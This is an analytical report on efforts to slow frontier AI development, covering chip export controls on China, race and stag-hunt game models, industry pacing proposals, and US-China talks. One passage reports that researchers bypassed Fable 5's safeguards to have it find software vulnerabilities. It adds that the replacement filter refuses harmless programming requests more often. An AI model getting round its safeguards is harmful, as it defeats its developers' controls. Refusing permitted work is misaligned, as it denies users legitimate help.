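| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | No | Yes | Among scientists | Other experiments |
| Cloned or edited children | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fertility treatment, embryo screening |
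| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Nuclear weapons, for some states |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | An ally's protection |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | In many countries | In some countries | Coal and gas |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary jets |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

AI's small number of producers is the feature that would most help efforts to restrict it. A handful of companies build frontier models, and their chips depend on the same few suppliers. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, considers this supply chain a significant source of leverage. He warns that governments would find it much harder to monitor research on methods.

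Governments can find a large data center, but they can't easily tell what its chips are doing. Korzekwa points out that anyone can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, whereas a data center training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. In this respect AI resembles biological weapons, which the Soviet Union could develop under cover of civilian research.

AI differs most from these technologies in the profit at stake. Nobody in the table gave up a business nearly as large as AI. States also hope that AI will make them richer and stronger than their rivals. Grace answers that an AI likely to destroy the world would be worthless to its maker, however large the apparent profits. But this gives developers a reason to stop only if they believe it, and those who don't are the most likely to continue.

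Many people fear AI, but the fear is not shared as it was in 1974, when the scientists doing recombinant DNA experiments raised the alarm and stopped. Leaders of AI companies have warned of catastrophe and kept building. Carlsmith argues that a state that feared losing control of advanced AI could have good reason to hold back as long as its rival did too. One major power that dismissed the danger could ruin such an arrangement. A disaster might change minds quickly, as it did in Germany, which decided to give up nuclear power within months of the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan. But the public reaction is hard to predict or steer, as Korzekwa notes. Much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, when it was a reason to design better reactors.

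Advanced AI also has partial substitutes. Companies could keep selling existing models during a pause, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed developing "tool AI" that avoids combining generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith expects people would lose more of AI's benefits with tool AI than Aguirre hopes. A smaller country could use an ally's AI, much as Japan relies on American nuclear weapons, but the United States and China would hardly trust each other to provide it.

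Restraint on AI might also have to work better than it did in these cases. The world has lived with nine nuclear states and three gene-edited children. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, so restraint as effective as that on nuclear power might not be enough. A delay of a few years is a more modest goal, which governments could achieve by stopping only the violators with enough chips to advance the frontier.

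## What have the export controls on AI chips achieved?

Since October 2022, the United States has limited which chips China can buy, and the Netherlands and Japan have joined it in restricting sales of chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls target advanced AI rather than the semiconductor industry. They are the most direct policy test so far of whether a shortage of chips slows AI developers, but they test this only on China, while the leading developers in the United States buy as many chips as they can.

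### How the rules changed

The first controls required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and in practice officials refused to grant licences. The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly. In late 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, which banned the H800 too. It also started requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

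Nvidia then designed the H20, a legal chip that calculated far more slowly than the banned H100 but had very fast memory. Memory speed matters most for inference, which means running a finished model, and the H20 was about 20 percent faster than the H100 at this, according to the think tank IFP. The H20 was also useful for training, because reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The rule let close allies buy freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China cut off. SemiAnalysis expected it to have little effect on total chip shipments, because American cloud companies would build data centers where the rule allowed. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

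Trump's policy changed direction several times. His administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). About two weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track the H20 or turn it off remotely, and Nvidia denied that anyone could, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would consider each application for the H200 and weaker chips individually instead of presuming a refusal.

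Chinese companies could still legally rent banned chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. Under the new rule, a data center anywhere needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). At about 15,800 units per H100, the limit is roughly 760 H100s, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years on that many. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports.

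As of December 2026, China can't buy Nvidia's newest chips, can apply for the H200, and is losing access to large rented clusters. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. The Senate is considering tighter controls, including a bill to track chips after sale, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

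### How much computing power China has

China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 5.5 percent, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports that Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis gives China about 18 percent of AI chips but only about 10 percent of AI computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips. The United States acquired 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, Epoch AI estimated China's share at about 15 percent, according to Tao (2025) in *China's AI compute centers*, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Chinese state media report a share of 21 percent, but that figure covers all computing.

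The American lead in AI computing power is therefore between seven and nine to one. The world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with a seventh to a ninth of the American total is 20 to 22 months behind.

China also has few very large data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three among the 60 or so largest in the world. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the usual allowance, so China's weaker chips need more electricity for the same amount of computing.

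But Horinger is big enough to train a strong model. At 40 percent of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. Buggy software would probably make Huawei's chips slower in practice, but even at half the speed the run would take less than three months. China does not have enough chips to run many experiments, train several models and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time.

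### Chinese chip production

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it makes fine circuits by repeating the printing process on older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. SemiAnalysis found that a low share of SMIC's most advanced chips worked. SMIC also used little of its capacity for AI chips, because smaller phone processors were more profitable.

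High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer, because the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects that to fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold, so its lead in total computing power produced would shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output in 2028 would rise from about 1 percent of Nvidia's to about 11 percent.

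Chinese memory makers could exceed these projections. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic to get around its lack of EUV machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip built this way before 2030.

### Smuggling and renting

In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

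SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At one kilowatt per chip, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 18 data centers the size of Horinger. Outsiders can't check the estimate, and probably no one can count smuggled goods precisely. Even this much smuggling would not transform China's position. Liang's figures imply a world total of around 44 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's estimate missed every smuggled chip, China's share would be about 13 percent instead of 10.

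The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. One of its former executives reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia did not put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025, and the criminal investigation is still open. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, so diplomacy may have weakened enforcement.

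Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and broke no rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called it the "path of least resistance". Because Chinese developers could rent chips, estimates of the chips inside China understate what they could use. The November rule has already had some effect. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled, and Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

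### How far Chinese models trail

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang estimated that the United States led China by six to nine months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of seven months since 2023, so the gap has hardly changed in three years. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), RAND expected China to match American models by the end of 2025 and the United States to keep its lead in computing power.

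Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, was the strongest open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3. That ranking excludes the best American models, whose weights are not public. Alibaba said its Qwen4-Max, launched in mid-November, rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but a developer's own comparison is weak evidence. Alibaba did not release the model's weights.

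A lag of six to nine months is much shorter than a 20-month deficit in computing power, but much of the difference disappears when companies are compared instead of countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. That is nine months of growth at the rate Anthropic's compute is growing, or thirteen at the rate the world's is. Distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the output of stronger ones, explains some of the rest.

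### Did the controls hold China back or push it forward?

On one reading, the controls deprived China of a great deal of computing power and kept its developers behind. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, which suggests that domestic chips were not good enough or not plentiful enough. The CFR, an American think tank, calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

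But forecasts of how much the H200 would help China can be exaggerated. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the January rule would allow about 890,000 of the chips to be exported to China and raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent. This implies a baseline of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, much less than other estimates of what China has. If China has 10 percent of the world's processing power, the same chips would raise its total by about 20 percent. China is also unlikely to have received close to 890,000 in the first half of 2026, when the American share of new computing power was still rising.

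Another reading is that the controls pushed China to build its own chip supply and find more efficient methods. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the controls a "failure" that gave Chinese companies "the spirit" to compete, and said they cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent. Huang has a commercial interest in ending the controls, but China has made real progress. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips.

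It is harder to show that the controls caused this progress. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the first controls. But analysts had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before the controls began, and China had subsidised its chip industry heavily since 2014. The argument that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient has a similar weakness, because American developers, who had far more chips, also learned to train frontier models with less compute.

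Both readings can be partly right, because the shortage came at once and a domestic chip industry takes a decade or more to build. The evidence so far favours the first for the 2020s. Three developments would help to settle the matter:

- The rental rule takes full effect in February 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind over the following year, computing power was holding them back. If the gap stays at six to nine months, distillation and better methods matter more.
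- If Huawei's output reaches a tenth of Nvidia's by 2028 without smuggled memory, China's industry will have grown far faster than Epoch AI expects, which would support the second reading.
- Chinese companies' choices between foreign and domestic chips would show which they prefer, but only if Beijing let them choose freely. Its questions about the H20 suggest that it may not.

### What carries over to a joint restriction

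For the development of advanced AI as a whole, the controls have mostly changed who gets the chips, and world computing power more than tripled every year while they were in force. Memory is scarce, so when Nvidia doesn't make a chip for China, the memory goes into a chip for someone else. IFP calculates that each H200 made for export uses factory capacity that could have produced 1.7 times as much processing performance in newer chips. By preventing such exports, the United States may have slightly sped up its own developers.

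A joint restriction by the United States and China could rely on the same suppliers. A few companies' refusal to sell has kept China, a rich and determined country, short of leading chips for four years. The controls also show where a rule based on hardware is likely to fail. Nvidia twice designed a chip just below the legal limit, and officials took about a year to ban the first and longer to act on the second. After restricting sales to Chinese companies abroad, they took three more years to restrict renting. A joint limit would therefore have to cover both the sale and the use of chips from the start.

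Smuggling might be easier to stop under a joint restriction. Beijing now has little reason to stop it, and IAPS considers it nearly impossible to verify who uses a chip once it is in China. If China agreed to a limit, it could prosecute smugglers and admit inspectors, though the inspectors would still have to find any chips the government chose to hide. The rivalry between the United States and China has made such checks harder to propose, since Chinese officials now suspect that American chips contain tracking devices.

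Other parts of a joint restriction would be harder. The export controls didn't limit how many chips American companies could use, whereas a joint restriction would have to limit the richest buyers in the world. Nvidia could sell Americans the chips it couldn't sell to China, but it would have no such alternative if both countries stopped buying. The United States relaxed its controls on the H20 and the H200 even though Nvidia had that alternative.

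The controls also give China a reason to build a supply chain that foreigners can't cut off. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that outsiders have already lost their leverage over China's AI. Huawei's projected output in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's, falls far short of supporting that claim. But if Huawei's stacked chips work in the 2030s, enforcing a limit through TSMC and ASML would no longer be enough, and China would have to restrain its own factories.

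## Can rival companies and governments agree to slow down?

The United States imposed its export controls without China's consent, but a limit on everyone's AI development would need the consent of the companies and governments competing hardest. Each would have to decide without being sure what the others were doing.

### Two ways to describe the race

Suppose two developers or two countries, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing. The numbers show how much each side values each outcome.

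| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down is unlikely to hold, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it knew the other would keep it.

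In the second table, a developer that races alone endangers itself as well as its rival. It may win and then lose control of what it has built, so winning alone is worth less to it than a safe draw.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 3 |
| A races | A 3, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. A should now pace if B paces and race if B races. If B paces with probability p:

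A's expected result from pacing = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

A's expected result from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is the probability that the other developer slows down, slowing down is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 1/2. Two developers who would both prefer to slow down will still race if each thinks the other will probably race. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling.

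Verification lowers the threshold. If A discovers early enough that B is racing, A can start racing too and get 2 instead of 1. With an even chance of discovering it in time, pacing is A's better choice once p exceeds one third. With an 80 percent chance, p only has to exceed one sixth. Additional rivals raise the threshold. If there are four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the result by racing, each must have about an 84 percent probability of pacing for there to be an even chance that all four do.

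The players' beliefs determine which table applies. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds it, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if they pace together, with neither rushing. Suppose the first country values extinction at 0, its own victory at 1, its rival's victory at r, and a shared outcome at (1 + r)/2, halfway between the two victories. Racing alone is then worth 0.5 to the first country, and pacing together is worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2, which is higher if r is more than one ninth.

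At these odds, even a government that strongly dislikes its rival should pace if the rival does. But a government that considers its rival's victory no better than extinction should race. A government that doesn't believe in the danger should also race, and Carlsmith notes that it wouldn't even want an agreement. Neither table describes such a government, and verification wouldn't change its mind.

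### Why a close race leaves little room for caution

Developers can also race by cutting precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

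When two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60 percent. The danger is greatest when enemies are nearly level, and additional teams can increase it.

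A more surprising result is that teams take greater risks when they know one another's capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their models' progress in late 2026, partly to make a common limit possible. Without a limit, companies mostly learn from such figures how close the race is. Information about whether rivals are keeping their promises reduces risk-taking, as the second table shows.

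The model treats safety only as a disadvantage, which is too pessimistic. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which safety attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company. It is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, but delaying its best model for six months would hurt a company much more than losing a few job candidates.

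### Petitions from outside the industry, 2023–2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No lab agreed to pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but Google was training its Gemini model by May. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

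Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when models couldn't yet deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, because developers couldn't have used the time to learn much about preventing either. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The same institute published a shorter statement in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, but no country adopted the ban.

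At the United Nations in September 2025, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented an appeal from more than 200 prominent people asking governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Two days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can restrict a developer.

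These petitions required almost no sacrifice from the signatories and gave a developer no assurance that its rivals would stop. If company leaders thought the first table described their situation, they had no reason to comply. If they thought the second did, they still needed evidence that the others would stop.

### Appeals from inside the companies in 2026

In 2026 the people building frontier models began to ask for a slowdown. On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI had come in doing AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called it arguably the most important event in an eventful month for the company. Some coverage went further than the report, including the headline of CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The article itself explains that a real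 pause would need several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the proposal as conditional and collective, and places the report within Anthropic's long effort to build a reputation for safety. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind without making AI much safer. It did not stop, as the second table predicts for a company that expects its rivals to race. Five days after the report, it released its most capable models yet, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

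In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

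Employees can influence their companies more than outside petitioners can, and AI companies find it hard to replace senior researchers. But nobody who signed promised to leave if the request failed.

Amodei published a three-step plan in September:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much as an employee would have.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
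- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei adds that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, recommends similar steps for the whole industry. In November he also proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI research done by AI, and Anthropic postponed its next large pretraining run. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies supported his call within two days. Their support isn't binding, and the second step has not yet produced a common limit.

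OpenAI came closest to proposing an agreement to slow down. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies measure progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He also suggested common limits, each with a safety check, which Altman and Greg Brockman turned into a company proposal on November 30 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise as confidence in safety increased and people's own abilities grew.

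*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company wants the first check to be about how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. OpenAI says it did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. In the same post, though, it praises competition for driving progress.

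OpenAI's August pause made it a lone pacer, and nothing suggests that any rival slowed down in response.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, three days after the models' release, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off all users of both models.

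The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't affect.

The government removed the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases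 but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give the government expanded access to important models before release. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

This intervention was much faster than any petition or treaty could be, but its legal basis was uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published the order, which Anthropic described as citing "national security authorities".

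The order probably had almost no effect on the pace of AI development. It restricted who could use two finished models, but Anthropic remained free to train the next one, which it released in August. Foreign employees may have worked more slowly during the two weeks they lost access to the company's best research tool. Export controls are also poorly suited to slowing AI development, because they govern what foreigners receive, and an American company can train a model with American staff on American chips. To stop a training run, a government would need a different power, probably from Congress. The episode does suggest that a large American company would obey such an order at once.

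### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on September 25, 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence".

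Amodei welcomed the safety channel as a hotline for reporting incidents, but *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only an agreement to discuss how the two governments might notify each other. It quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

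Presidents Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI must remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

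None of these agreements limits how capable a model may become or how fast anyone may build it. A rule about military decisions restricts how AI is used, and a hotline helps after something has gone wrong. Such contacts can still make a later agreement easier. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later, and at that pace an AI agreement would arrive in 2035.

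Both governments also sent mixed signals. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which gave China another reason to think that Washington wanted to win the race. Xi's remarks about human control are easy to make while China is behind, because a general slowdown would hurt the United States more. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether either one believes the second table describes its situation. Trump's public statements suggest that he doesn't believe it does, or at least didn't in November.

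### Could American companies legally agree?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rival companies to delay better products could well be one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled that year. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

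Companies that broke antitrust law could face criminal charges and have to pay three times the damage they caused. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The Justice Department, Trump's main guardrail for AI, is also one of the agencies that would prosecute violations.

Antitrust law makes a private deal between rivals difficult but leaves other routes open. Each company can decide on its own to slow down. Rivals can also legally lobby together for a law that restricts all of them, which would remove the need for an agreement among themselves. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects those who follow them from antitrust claims. The obstacle is therefore mainly political, because an administration could either permit coordination fairly quickly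 or use antitrust law to stop it.

### How much time the American lead can buy

A domestic agreement would slow only American companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four weeks before the June order, calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China's government, which the company fears would use AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale. Opponents of a slowdown usually make the same argument.

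The size of the lead limits what a slowdown by one side can achieve. Carlsmith calls such a slowdown "burning a lead". If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind and keep their present pace, American companies could stop for six to nine months, or work at half speed for 12 to 18 months, before losing their lead. Either way, they would delay progress at the frontier by six to nine months.

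That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. To gain more time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too, which is why he combines pacing with strict export controls. The controls may gain time, but they make China less likely to trust an American offer to slow down.

The lead might last somewhat longer than this calculation implies, because Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy and less compute to pull ahead with. But one side's slowdown is hard to reverse quickly if researchers have moved to other employers or investors have lost interest.

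A voluntary agreement has a similar weakness within the United States. The developers most willing to sign are likely to be the most careful, so the careless ones could take the lead. A law would avoid this by binding every developer. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about domestic regulation than about an international agreement, though still fairly pessimistic overall. Governments already require companies to prove that an aircraft or a drug is safe before they sell it, and he thinks it reasonable to demand at least as much from a developer whose mistake might kill everyone.

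### When restraint would backfire

Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down, but thinks a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. He worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve AI models without making any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. No neutral regulator exists above the United States and China, so international restraint might give enormous power to whoever controls a single joint AI project, or to whoever controls a country that uses military superiority to impose limits on the rest.

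Carlsmith also gives the reply that an unrestrained race may leave one company or government just as dominant. A slowdown would give countries time to prepare, and they could divide the oversight between several bodies or give the agreement an expiry date. Which danger is greater depends heavily on how the agreement is designed, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to have settled the question.

Restarting development may be harder than stopping it. Most supporters of a slowdown want development to continue once it is safe, so somebody has to judge when it is. A company can expect a national regulator to keep its methods secret, but an international body would include Chinese and American inspectors, and each country would assume that the other's inspectors were passing its methods home. The leading country would have to give up much of its advantage or accept a freeze with no agreed way to end it.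 Carlsmith thinks designing an institution that avoids this would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. A freeze with no agreed way to end it is simpler to draft, but he expects fewer governments to accept it.

Any limit on chips also weakens over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. Carlsmith uses an estimate that this amount halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer that broke the agreement with 10 percent of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent would do so in about four and a half. With the 3.5-fold yearly improvement that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the times fall to 1.8 and 3.7 years. Both sets of figures assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate during a pause. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding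 back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades.

Delay also has drawbacks even if everyone complies. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if advanced AI speeds up medicine, more people will die for each year of delay. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 percent a year, and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe not caused by AI at about 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence removed both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much we value future generations.

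He thinks the first few years of a slowdown would easily pass that test, because researchers would make the easiest safety improvements first. Bostrom, as Carlsmith summarises him, counts only people alive today and so favours a shorter delay, of a few years at most. In his model this holds even if the initial danger is 99 percent, because the decision depends on how fast the danger falls. A pause might not last, because governments answer to living voters, many of them old or ill, and would come under growing pressure to end it as the benefits they were giving up became clearer.

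Supporters of restraint reply that most people reject the idea before thinking about it. Grace mocks researchers who believe they might build "a god-machine" that remakes the world but consider it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. She argues that the range of possible methods deserves serious thought before anyone rejects the idea, though she doesn't insist that slowing down is right. Carlsmith adds that today's politics are a poor guide to what governments would do after AI had visibly transformed the economy or caused a disaster. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War, which few would have predicted in 1935.

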